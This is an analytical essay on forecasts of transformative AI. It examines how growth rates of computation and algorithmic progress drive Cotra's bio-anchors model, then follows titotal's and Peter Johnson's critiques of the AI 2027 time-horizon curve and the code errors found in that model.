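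Faster growth also reduces the anchors' effect on the forecast. Each order of magnitude in the computation requirement adds two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth a year, but just under one year at 10.7-fold. Lowering Cotra's requirement by four orders of magnitude would have made the date ten years earlier at the slower rate, but less than four years earlier at the faster one.

### Who questioned the rates before 2025

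Cotra herself identified her growth rate as the weak input, and Yudkowsky's 2021 test of 2006 techniques also suggested that it was too low. Some other early critics focused on other parts of the model. For example, Jennifer Lin's objection that re-running evolution would require a simulated environment concerned how much computation transformative AI would need, not how quickly that much would become available.

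According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that Cotra's model amounted to an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors every couple of years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, developers can eventually afford even an absurd method such as simulating all of animal evolution.

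Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's model was still useful for calculating when the computation would become affordable. He has a point, since nobody can work out from Moore's law alone whether to expect transformative AI in 2030 or 2080. But Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend heavily on a few growth rates. Cotra's model spreads its probability over roughly 20 orders of magnitude of training computation, so each extra order of magnitude of effective compute, whether from cheaper chips, higher spending or better algorithms, adds on average about 5 percentage points to the probability that somebody has enough.

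Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly, noting that Cotra had based the forecast on one paper about image classifiers. He said he did not blame her for admitting how little time she had spent on it, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". This was a good diagnosis, but he offered it as a reason to trust her numbers less, and readers could not have learned from it that the date was too late.

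Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, did correctly guess that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticized her use of single values for the inputs. Alexander thinks that using ranges instead might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes as each input varies. This could have shown how important these inputs were and given more probability to very early dates. Cotra had offered readers tools for changing the inputs themselves, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of current forecasts.

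Ranges would have helped less if Cotra had drawn them only from the evidence in her notes. Halving times of 13 to 36 months correspond to annual improvements of 26% to 90%. In the illustration that starts from 3.6-fold growth, this range gives a wait of 17 to 22 years, while the updated rates give 11.7 years. A sensitivity analysis could have led Cotra to spend more time on algorithmic progress, but she would also have had to allow for rates well outside the ones she had found to include the current estimate.

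In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She described several changes to the model, but none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the revision mainly to further thought and discussion, much less to events in the world. This complicates Alexander's conclusion that a single wrong input can ruin a forecast. Changing one number in the spreadsheet shows what the model would have given if Cotra had kept her other judgements the same. But if a higher rate had produced a date around 2030, which few people would have found believable in 2020, she might have reconsidered her anchors or their weights.

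Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's 2023 report argued in the opposite direction, giving five reasons to move its median dates later. Davidson encouraged him to publish it. Two years later, Crox's update moved the date about ten years earlier. A reader in 2023 who knew only that experts had criticized the report could not have told which way to adjust it.

Critics have also questioned the inputs to forecasts of much later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a forecast co-written by Ted Sanders put the cost of running transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Running costs matter because an AI system that could do a job will not replace the worker if it costs far more. If the estimate were eight orders of magnitude too high, the forecast date would be eight years too late if running costs fell tenfold a year, or nearly 17 years too late if they fell threefold. Nobody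 has yet run a transformative AI system, so Kokotajlo's objection casts doubt on the estimate but does not prove it wrong.

### The correct rate is still unsettled

Crox's correction relies on Epoch AI's 3-fold rate, and several other estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year, which would halve the computation needed every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold a year from the prices of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

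Other estimates are much higher. Eli Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is about 6.3-fold a year, which would make software responsible for 55% of progress. Epoch AI's website puts that share at 35%. Anson Ho, who worked on Epoch AI's estimate, informally suggested about 50%, apparently because the website's figure omits improvements that developers make after the main training run. But he also thought progress in the main training run had been somewhat slower than 3-fold a year in recent years.

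*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raises the possibility that catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier system's capability, is 60-fold a year. Some of the results, measured at particular levels of capability, imply rates of 16-fold to 26-fold a year, which a commenter found reasonable or perhaps slightly high.

Crox used a lower estimate, 1.5-fold a year, in his conservative scenario because some critics think Epoch AI confuses improvements that make existing models cheaper to run with those that make new, larger models more capable.

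These differences are large enough to change the forecast again. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing the twelve orders of magnitude in the illustration takes 16.4 years with algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year, 11.7 years at 3-fold and 8.9 years at 6.3-fold. At 60-fold it takes 5.1 years, which would have put transformative AI in 2025. It did not arrive then, so either the 60-fold rate does not hold all the way from GPT-3 to transformative AI, or the gap between them is larger than twelve orders of magnitude.

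There may be no single correct rate. In effective compute, a better algorithm counts as the same multiplier at every scale. Crox cites David Schneider-Joseph's observation that transformers outperform older network designs at the size of today's models but do worse at smaller sizes. Measurements on small models would understate such an improvement. Other refinements help one family of models but don't carry over to the next, so counting them would overstate lasting progress.

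Growth is also unlikely to stay constant. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, when the data centres for training and running the most advanced models would cost each company close to $1 trillion. In his central scenario, growth in physical computation slows from about 4-fold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, and algorithmic progress slows from 3-fold to 2.25-fold.

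He later conceded in the comments that he had probably underestimated the cost of the data centres. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, while the company's total computing bill for 2024 was $7 billion. If one training run takes only about 5% of a developer's computing budget, the developer has to pay for roughly twenty times as much computation as the run uses. Spending could therefore reach its limit sooner than a forecast based only on the cost of training runs would suggest.

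## The growth curve in the AI 2027 model

The forecast in the AI 2027 timelines model depends heavily on how fast time horizons grow and whether that growth speeds up. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no equation for their rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In a long critique in June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through their code and worked out the curve this rule produces. He found that the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years, and he thought Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to expect growth of that shape.

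### From the 10% rule to an infinite time horizon

Let T be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The first doubling takes T, the second T(1 − a), the third T(1 − a)², and so on. These terms form a geometric series, so:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ a. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Solving for n, and doubling the starting horizon H₀ that many times, gives the time horizon after a time t:

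H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at ÷ T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − a)

The AI 2027 model's central values were T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, which make k about 6.6. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The formula stops making sense after that point, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
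|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours (5 working years) | 64 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours (1.6 working months) |

titotal acknowledged that a curve like this can still be a reasonable approximation over a limited range. The program stops using it once AI reaches the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate of that horizon was ten working years, which the accelerating curve reaches in 37 months and the steady one in 73. Jurkovic's was 1.5 working months, which the accelerating curve reaches in 29 months and the steady one in 45. These figures leave out the research speed-up factor and some smaller adjustments. The shape of the curve therefore matters most if a superhuman coder must be able to handle very long tasks, as Lifland thinks.

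The curve is already very steep when it reaches Lifland's threshold. Going from ten working years to twenty takes about 25 days, even before accounting for AI speeding up research.

The original program gave T a range but used single values for a and the starting horizon, although METR's graph showed error bars around its estimates. Ignoring the uncertainty in the starting horizon makes little difference. If the true value were 7.5 minutes, AI would need one more doubling and would reach Lifland's threshold less than a month later on the accelerating curve and 4.5 months later on the steady one.

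The assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last matters much more. Lifland's threshold is 28 months away if the figure is 15%, but 51 months away if it is 5%. Titotal complained that the write-up never explained the choice of 10%. Lifland gave the figure a range in the May 2025 update, and his median moved by only about a month, probably because the range made some runs earlier and others later.

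### The nanosecond test

The starting horizon does not appear in T ÷ a. A Reddit user showed how this affects the forecast by changing the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The forecast still peaked in mid-2026, and the most likely year in Lifland's original version was also 2026. The median moved from August 2027 to 2035.

The formula explains both results. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, AI needs 52 doublings instead of 16 to reach ten working years. These take 19.5 years instead of six at a steady 4.5 months each, but just under 45 months instead of 37 on the accelerating curve, because the later doublings are very short. The peak, which comes from the accelerating runs, therefore barely moved, while the steady runs ended more than a decade later and made the median later too.

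Lifland and his colleagues answered in December 2025 that the test lowers the starting horizon without lengthening the initial doubling time to match. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a doubling time of 4.5 months applies to an AI with a 15-minute horizon. A much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. In May 2025, Lifland had similarly advised anyone who greatly lowered the starting horizon to lower the probability of superexponential growth as well.

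The shift makes a large difference. Extended backwards from 15 minutes, the 10% rule implies that the doubling that begins at 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and that AI takes roughly 159 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. The reply therefore answers the criticism that the curve ignores how capable AI is today.

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time. AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the current doubling time, so this happens in 25 to 90 months. Any run that used the accelerating curve with a doubling time in this range therefore had to reach a superhuman coder's time horizon by late 2032, however long that horizon was. The 10% did not come from a measurement. Lifland later wrote that the team had spent little time comparing possible functions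 before publishing and had used a simple one.

### The evidence that growth would accelerate

Lifland and Jurkovic first cited METR's data, in which time horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for a curve that keeps accelerating. AI companies had recently begun training models to do long tasks by themselves, which might have moved progress to a faster but steady pace. The speed-up could also be a one-time boost, as METR had warned in its report. By December Lifland agreed that the speed-up was not strong evidence and said he relied more on conceptual arguments.

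Another argument for acceleration, in a footnote to the original write-up, was that the delay between training and release was shrinking. OpenAI had reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training run, while xAI needed only one month for Grok 3. Titotal pointed out that this shrinking delay instead suggests a lower true growth rate. If the older models already existed months before their release, the same progress took longer than METR's graph implies. The AI 2027 team accepted this and marked the footnote as mistaken.

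They also argued from the difficulty of the tasks. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A month contains 20 working days, a little over four doublings, so under the 10% rule the later step should take AI about 64% as long as the earlier one. (Titotal wrote that the rule makes the later step 60% easier, but he probably meant 60% as hard.)

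He doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. There are many tutorials for short tasks but far fewer examples of year-long projects. He suggested that an amateur could perhaps do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. He thought the authors should have looked for a way to measure the difference, but neither side produced one.

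### Skills for long tasks

In his December reply, Lifland developed the argument from difficulty. A project that takes months requires making and revising plans, dividing the work into parts, judging which directions are promising, and noticing mistakes, and each part requires the same skills again. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which differs from one task to the next. An AI going from one-minute to two-minute tasks must therefore improve at many unrelated things, while one going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly needs to get better at planning and correcting itself. Lifland expected progress on closely related skills to be more sudden.

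One commenter objected that the skills may not carry over so smoothly. Tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours might need abilities that shorter ones don't, such as learning during the work, and more computation alone might not give AI these abilities. Lifland had offered his argument as an aid to intuition and did not claim to have conclusive evidence.

His own estimates fit the curve imperfectly. He rated the relative difficulty of doublings at various time horizons before checking what his ratings implied for the formula. Judging by those ratings, the curve accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. From his experience of coding, he expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, but the formula applies it from 15 minutes onwards.

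The May 2025 update had partly addressed this. Lifland lowered the chance of an accelerating curve from the start to 25%, from 45%, and let most of the other runs switch from steady to accelerating growth at some longer horizon, so that about 90% of runs would eventually accelerate. The change moved the median of the time-horizon method about five months later. Titotal found the delayed switch even harder to justify, because METR's recent speed-up no longer supports a model in which growth is still steady today. The argument from long-task skills does give a reason for a delay, but Lifland didn't set it out until December.

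### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

Lifland argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which an exponential curve never does. METR had made a similar argument in its report. The original AI 2027 write-up included the idea in a footnote and expressed doubt that horizons would ever become infinite under METR's definition, because success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. By December, the idea was one of Lifland's two main arguments.

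Titotal thought the idea of an infinite time horizon unreasonable. A task with a 1,000-year horizon would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, and an AI that could do such tasks reliably would be a superintelligence. An AI with an infinite horizon would be able to complete tasks that would take a person forever.

Some of this disagreement arises because the length of a task can mean two things. METR defines it by how long people take, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to match people on every task that people can do, given a comparable amount of time. If length instead means difficulty, such as the number of steps, there will always be some task too hard for any AI. Lifland used METR's definition and added limits on the AI's speed and use of computation.

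Lifland tested the idea with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times faster than normal. Suppose a coder completes a very long task on only 2% of attempts. A sped-up coder could make 100 attempts in the same time. If the attempts are independent and the coder can tell which one worked, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, which is above the 80% that the time horizon requires. So an AI much faster than people might stay above 80% on tasks of every length, though Lifland said he was not certain.

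Even if Lifland is right about the end point, his argument doesn't establish when growth begins to outpace an exponential. He conceded that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the critical amount of compute, but he thought such a sharp transition was unlikely.

Titotal also objected to the speed of the final stretch. With the authors' central values, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. He asked what could improve an AI that quickly when its developers would have barely any more chips, data or staff. The AI's own research cannot explain this, because the model counts it separately through the research speed-up factor. He suspected that the authors had counted some acceleration twice.

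This objection matters less for the forecast because the program normally stops well before 1,000 years. But the doubling time is already 25 days at Lifland's central threshold, so a milder version of the objection applies within the range the model uses.

Lifland now says that he should have given superexponential growth more than his original 45% weight. A commenter on titotal's critique had pointed out why this weight matters so much. If nearly every superexponential run finished before nearly every exponential one, a weight of 45% would put the overall median among the fastest exponential runs. Widening the uncertainty about the exponential growth rate would then make the median earlier. Raising the weight above 50% would move the median into the superexponential runs. In practice the two sets of runs overlap, so the effect is less abrupt, but a modest change in the weight can still move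 the median considerably.

### Other curves through the same data

METR's graph had only 11 data points, and titotal showed that two different curves fit them almost equally well. One uses the same formula as the AI 2027 model, with values chosen to match the data: a starting time horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling that takes 4.6 months, and each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other, which he called "quadexp", has an exponent that grows with the square of time, so its growth keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. Both curves have three adjustable values, and both fit the data better than the curves that the AI 2027 model used. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives one of a few months.

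Titotal then drew six curves, each with a possible justification. He did not endorse any of them or consider them equally likely. The table shows when each curve reaches the two authors' central thresholds.

| Story | Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 working months) | Lifland's threshold (10 working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster acceleration | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
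| AI 2027 | Accelerating curve with Jurkovic's central values and research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | Steady doublings at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Long-term trend | Steady doublings at METR's rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Rapid growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

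Each story has a reason for treating some of the data as more informative than the rest. The "new normal" story, for example, leaves out everything before 2024, and the "last gasp" story relies on the observation that most exponential growth eventually stops. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the data, and said this part of the critique would have suited their own blog.

In the "new normal" story, AI passes Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 without any acceleration, as one defender of AI 2027 pointed out in reply to titotal. Someone who accepts that threshold and the recent growth rate can therefore reject superexponential growth and still expect a superhuman coder at about the time the scenario describes. The shape of the curve can change the date much more under Lifland's higher threshold.

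Titotal's fits show that those 11 points are not enough to choose between the curves. They don't rule out the accelerating curve, since one of his two best fits uses the same formula. He also ran the published program backwards and found that the AI 2027 curve fitted past data poorly, but this was largely due to a coding error in the research speed-up factor.

### What METR's newer data can decide

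GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, provided an early test. It had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, and Lifland and his colleagues calculated the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 15 minutes. Counting from that model's release in February, they got about 7 months, which matches METR's long-term trend. Counting from 1 April, the starting date in their simulations, they got about 4 months and concluded that growth was on the faster trend. But they counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2. The correct doubling time is about 5.3 months, which is between the two trends, though one model could not have settled which trend growth was following.

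By 2026 there was clearer evidence against the slow trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that horizons at 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least four times in about 13 months, compared with fewer than two doublings at a rate of one every 7 months.

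The same result does little to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. Over 13 months, the AI 2027 curve gives 3.2 doublings, and a constant doubling time of 3.5 months gives 3.7. Both are a little below what METR measured, and a slightly shorter doubling time would bring either up to four.

METR also warned that its current tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the accelerating and steady curves are still close together at that point. Horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as those at 50%, so 16 hours at 50% corresponds to roughly 3 hours at 80%. Starting from 15 minutes, the accelerating curve reaches roughly 3 hours in 14.5 months, while a curve that doubles every 4.5 months takes about 16.6. After one year the two curves differ by about 20%. METR lowered some recent values by as much as that when it corrected its analysis in March 2026.

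Horizons at 80% success will stay within the range of METR's tasks for longer, which should make the curve somewhat easier to test. On the AI 2027 curve, they reach 16 hours after 21 months, compared with 27 months if they double every 4.5 months. But they would also reach 16 hours in 21 months if they doubled every 3.5 months, so reaching it on schedule would not show that growth had accelerated. Researchers would have to see the doubling times get shorter, and the error in each measurement is large enough to hide a 10% change from one doubling to the next.

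METR could quickly tell the curves apart by testing longer tasks. After three years the accelerating curve reaches 9,900 hours, while steady doubling every 3.5 months gives about 310. But METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks or months on each task to find out how long it takes. Lifland and his colleagues noted that METR's tasks take people at most 30 hours, and did not think it practical to extend the tasks to the lengths their forecast needs.

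### The December 2025 AI Futures Model

The group behind AI 2027 released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require, and then estimates when a company will have that much. Later stages of the model, which describe how AI takes over the rest of AI research, do not use time horizons.

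The growth curve has the same form as before, with effective compute in place of time. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes c orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before, then:

effective compute for an infinite horizon = c ÷ (1 − d) orders of magnitude

Growth accelerates when d is below 1, and every doubling takes the same amount when d is 1. The original model's 10% rule corresponds to d = 0.9. Lifland's median is now 0.92, which raises the total from 10c to 12.5c. He tried other functions that might fit his intuitions better but found none as simple. He rejected much lower values of d, such as 0.7, partly because they fit the past poorly.

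Measuring progress in effective compute addresses some of the doubts about timing. The infinite horizon arrives later if companies run short of money or chips, because effective compute grows more slowly, and sooner if AI speeds up research. The new model also gives later dates than the old one. Lifland's median from the model was late 2030, and his overall median was mid-2032 after he allowed for errors and possible shortages of training data. The group attributed most of the delay to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, so the later dates do not mean it had lost confidence in the curve.

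The result still depends heavily on d. When one reader set d to 1 on the model's website, which leaves growth exponential in effective compute, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2042, about a decade later than the dates the group favoured.

Titotal was reluctant to review another model, though he said he might eventually, and he wanted the group to test it against actual data. He thought METR's simple exponential had held up for nearly a year, while the prediction of superexponential growth had not. METR's spring 2026 measurements weaken this comparison because they do not fit a 7-month doubling time either. His request for a test is still reasonable, but METR's current tasks cannot provide a decisive one.

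*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), published a month before the new model, explains the same data differently. It treats the growth of time horizons as proportional to the growth of compute, and presents some experimental evidence, which it describes as limited. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, AI would in some cases reach a one-month horizon at 80% success 7 years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Slower compute growth also delays the milestone in the AI Futures Model. The main difference is that later doublings in that model need less compute than earlier ones, so a slowdown causes less delay.

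Other critics are more concerned with what the time horizon measures than with the shape of the curve. One commenter thought it mattered less whether an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks arrived in three years or seven than whether it would be close to transforming the economy. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the answers. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has pointed out that time horizons vary widely between kinds of work, and that many jobs consist of tasks that are hard to separate. This would help explain why people still write most of their own emails, although few emails take an hour. Users of the AI Futures Model can allow for such differences by adding effective compute beyond the required time horizon, but must judge for themselves how much to add.

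## Code errors in the AI 2027 model and their effect on its dates

The AI 2027 program uses the growth curve to calculate how much progress AI must make before a superhuman coder arrives, measured in months at the 2024 pace of research. It then converts this to calendar months, assuming that AI systems increasingly help with the research. A mistake in this second step made Lifland's median date about nine months too early. The physicist titotal found the symptom by running the program backwards, as described in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland and his colleagues explained the cause in December 2025.

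### From AI help to faster research

Suppose a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away, which is roughly Lifland's median in the time-horizon method. The program starts with a research speed-up factor of about 1.1, meaning that AI tools already make algorithmic progress 10% faster. The factor reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the time in between, the published program used this formula, where x is the share of the 60 months completed so far:

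research speed-up factor = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

The factor applies only to algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from extra computing power, which AI help does not speed up. The program therefore averages the factor with 1. On the first day the overall pace is 1.05, so one calendar day brings 1.05 days of progress. The program adds that to the total and recalculates the factor for the next day. By the last day the overall pace is 4.75.

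At these rates, 60 months of progress take about 31 calendar months. (The program also slows progress after 2029, when Lifland expected growth in investment and researcher numbers to falter, but this example ends before then.) The speed-ups also have a large effect in the RE-Bench method, where Lifland's median was four years later without them.

### Running the program backwards

Lifland and Jurkovic did not run a backcast before publishing. Titotal thought the model should pass one because 2025 was not a special year, so a formula that describes how AI help will grow from then on should also describe how it grew before.

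He ran the model backwards by making each time step negative. If the overall pace is 1.05 today, AI made 1.05 days of progress yesterday, so it began yesterday 1.05 days further from the goal. The formula gives a slightly lower pace at that point, so AI made slightly less progress the day before, and so on into the past.

The model's pace for 2022 is around 0.6. The current value is 1.05 if it includes computing power and 1.1 if it doesn't, so AI progress would have been 75% to 83% faster in 2025 than in 2022. (Titotal gave 66%, which would be right for a current value of 1.) Jurkovic's estimate was much lower. He thought the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. For earlier years, the model's pace approaches 0.5, which would imply that there was no algorithmic progress before AI could help with it.

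The starting value of 1.1 came from Jurkovic's range, whose geometric mean is a gain of about 9.5%. Titotal suspected that the forecasters had entered this number and assumed the model would then agree with the estimate. But agreement also requires a factor of about 1 in 2022. He calculated that the formula could meet both conditions only if the factor were 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrived, which is hardly any acceleration. He concluded that the equation was bad and nobody had justified it.

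### A missing subtraction

Lifland's explanation was that the code did not contain the equation he had intended. He had wanted to interpolate the amount by which the factor exceeds 1, and then add the 1 back:

research speed-up factor = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

The published code left out the subtraction and the addition. Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but they give different values in between. Halfway, the published formula gives the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The intended formula takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 and adds 1, which gives 1.87.

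| Share of the required progress completed | Factor in the published code | Factor Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (30 months of progress before the start) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

With the intended formula, the 60 months of progress take 39 calendar months instead of 31. This difference of almost 8 months is close to the 9-month delay that Lifland and his colleagues found when they corrected the full simulation.

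Lifland reasoned that doubling a small speed-up is about as hard as doubling a large one, so going from a 10% gain to a 20% gain should take as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. In the published version, the whole factor doubles at regular intervals, rather than just the gain, so AI goes from adding 10% to the pace of algorithmic research to more than doubling that pace within the first third of the run.

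There is some evidence that Lifland intended this. The program stores and labels both estimates as the factor minus 1, which would be strange if he had meant to interpolate the whole factor. A critic had posted part of the settings file, including those labels, before titotal's article appeared, so Lifland could not have added them in response to it. He accepted responsibility for the bug and said it was simple enough that he should have caught it.

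However, the write-up had not stated the formula, so titotal could not have known that the code differed from the plan. His complaint about the lack of justification also applies to the corrected version. Lifland called that version the simplest method that seemed about right, and he had no measurements showing that AI speeds up research along this curve.

He and his colleagues did compare the corrected formula with the past, but they used their own estimates of past speedups. Six people, including Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo, estimated how much various AI systems had sped up research. Their combined estimates were speedup factors of 1.0008 for GPT-3 and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These imply that the gain from AI help grew about 110-fold in just under five years, while under the formula it grows 75-fold over the next 60 months of progress. The rates are similar, so the corrected formula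 is at least consistent with what the six believed.

The comparison also exposed a second mistake, in which the program counted some of the speedup from AI tools twice. The program measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, which by these estimates already included a 3% to 8% speedup from AI tools, but its starting factor of 1.1 is relative to research without any AI. Lowering the starting factor to 1.04 in the corrected 60-month example would add another three to four months.

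### Past time horizons

Titotal also compared the model's past time horizons with METR's measurements. He found that the exponential runs matched loosely and the superexponential runs did not match at all. Lifland and his colleagues repeated the test with Lifland's inputs and got a similar result. The mismatch was largely due to the bug, which made past research too slow and therefore made past time horizons grow too slowly.

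GPT-3 had a time horizon of 2 seconds at 80% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about 57 months later, had one of 15 minutes, which is 8.8 doublings longer. The table uses a simplified calculation with central values to show how long those doublings take under each formula, again assuming a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away.

| Growth of time horizons | Published formula | Corrected formula |
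|---|---|---|
| Exponential (every doubling 4.5 months) | 50 months | 39 months |
| Superexponential (each doubling 10% shorter) | 100 months | 68 months |

Correcting the formula reduces the superexponential error from 43 months to 11 and increases the exponential error from 7 months to 18. The exponential runs had fitted the early data by accident. A doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for the years before 2024, but at a research pace of 0.6 it becomes 7.5 months, which is close to METR's long-term trend.

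The correction partly answers titotal's objection that the superexponential curve could not reproduce the past. In the full comparison, the exponential curve now fits the three earliest points worse and the points from 2024 onwards better. Lifland and his colleagues had expected the exponential curve to fit the early data badly because they had chosen a doubling time shorter than the historical one. They said the superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck, and that they would have found the bug if they had run this test before publishing.

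The improved fit is still weak evidence for superexponential growth, because it improved most for the measurements from before GPT-3.5. Lifland and his colleagues put little weight on those measurements, because METR used a different set of very short tasks to make them. They also thought GPT-3's horizon should be about zero.

The backcast of the RE-Bench method still had problems after this correction. The method starts extending time horizons only once AI has reached the target RE-Bench score, which takes about 1.8 years with Lifland's central values. It then uses a doubling time of about 3 months instead of 4.5, even in the runs with supposedly steady growth. Titotal found that the resulting exponential curve was far from METR's data. The curve made it look as though AI progress would stop for two years and then resume as before.

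Lifland and his colleagues replied that this method measures time horizons against top experts, while METR does not. Adjusting for the difference would raise both curves perhaps fivefold, but they agreed that the exponential curve would still fit poorly. They also conceded that the shorter doubling time was not ideal for the exponential runs. Titotal found another inconsistency. The estimate for working on large codebases assumed a doubling time of 3 months at a stage when the superexponential runs would already have reached about 1.3 months. Lifland and his colleagues said he might be right, and they later removed RE-Bench from the model.

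### Peter Johnson's findings

Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong, examined the program before titotal did. He mainly objected that a few assumptions nearly determined the result, so evidence about current AI hardly affected it. Looking only at the superexponential runs, he raised the current time horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, almost a millionfold. The dates barely changed, for the same reason as in the nanosecond test. Lifland disagreed at first but later accepted that the program behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

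Johnson also ran the exponential simulations with and without the research speed-ups, and called the speed-ups "extremely determinate of the results". He thought combining them with superexponential growth counted the same evidence twice, because AI help with research could have caused the recent faster growth in time horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic cited as evidence for superexponential growth. Lifland answered that the research speed-ups and superexponential growth were separate processes and that both belonged in the model.

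Johnson was right about the published formula. It made past research so much slower that it could explain why a doubling had taken 7 months over the long term but only about 4.5 months by 2025. Under the intended formula, AI help adds only about 5% to the overall pace by early 2025, far too little to explain the change.

Johnson also criticized the range of doubling times in the RE-Bench method, which has an 80% interval of about 0.5 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 9 months in the time-horizon method. Because the distribution is lognormal, widening the range lowers the median from 4.7 months to 3 but raises the mean from 5.4 months to 8. In the fastest tenth of runs, time horizons double every half month or faster. Johnson objected that the forecasters' uncertainty alone was producing very early dates.

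He recommended an inverse Gaussian, which is also skewed but gives much less probability to values near zero. He first thought the problem seriously affected both methods, but later concluded that only the RE-Bench method had ranges wide enough for it to matter much. He said he would trust the model more, and find a superhuman coder before 2030 more believable, if the forecasters made the earliest dates less likely and kept the median about the same.

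Johnson also made a mistake when he tested the assumption that algorithms account for half of AI progress. His chart showed that reducing their share to a third would delay the median by almost two years. He then labelled the chart wrong and put the delay at about half a year. With the published formula, the same change adds five months in the 60-month example, which supports his correction.

### How far the dates moved

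All of the following figures are for Lifland's inputs in the time-horizon method.

| Version | Median date for a superhuman coder | Probability by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 | about 55% |
| Original with the speed-up formula corrected | about May 2028 | not reported |
| With all corrections and improvements | November 2029 | about 30% |

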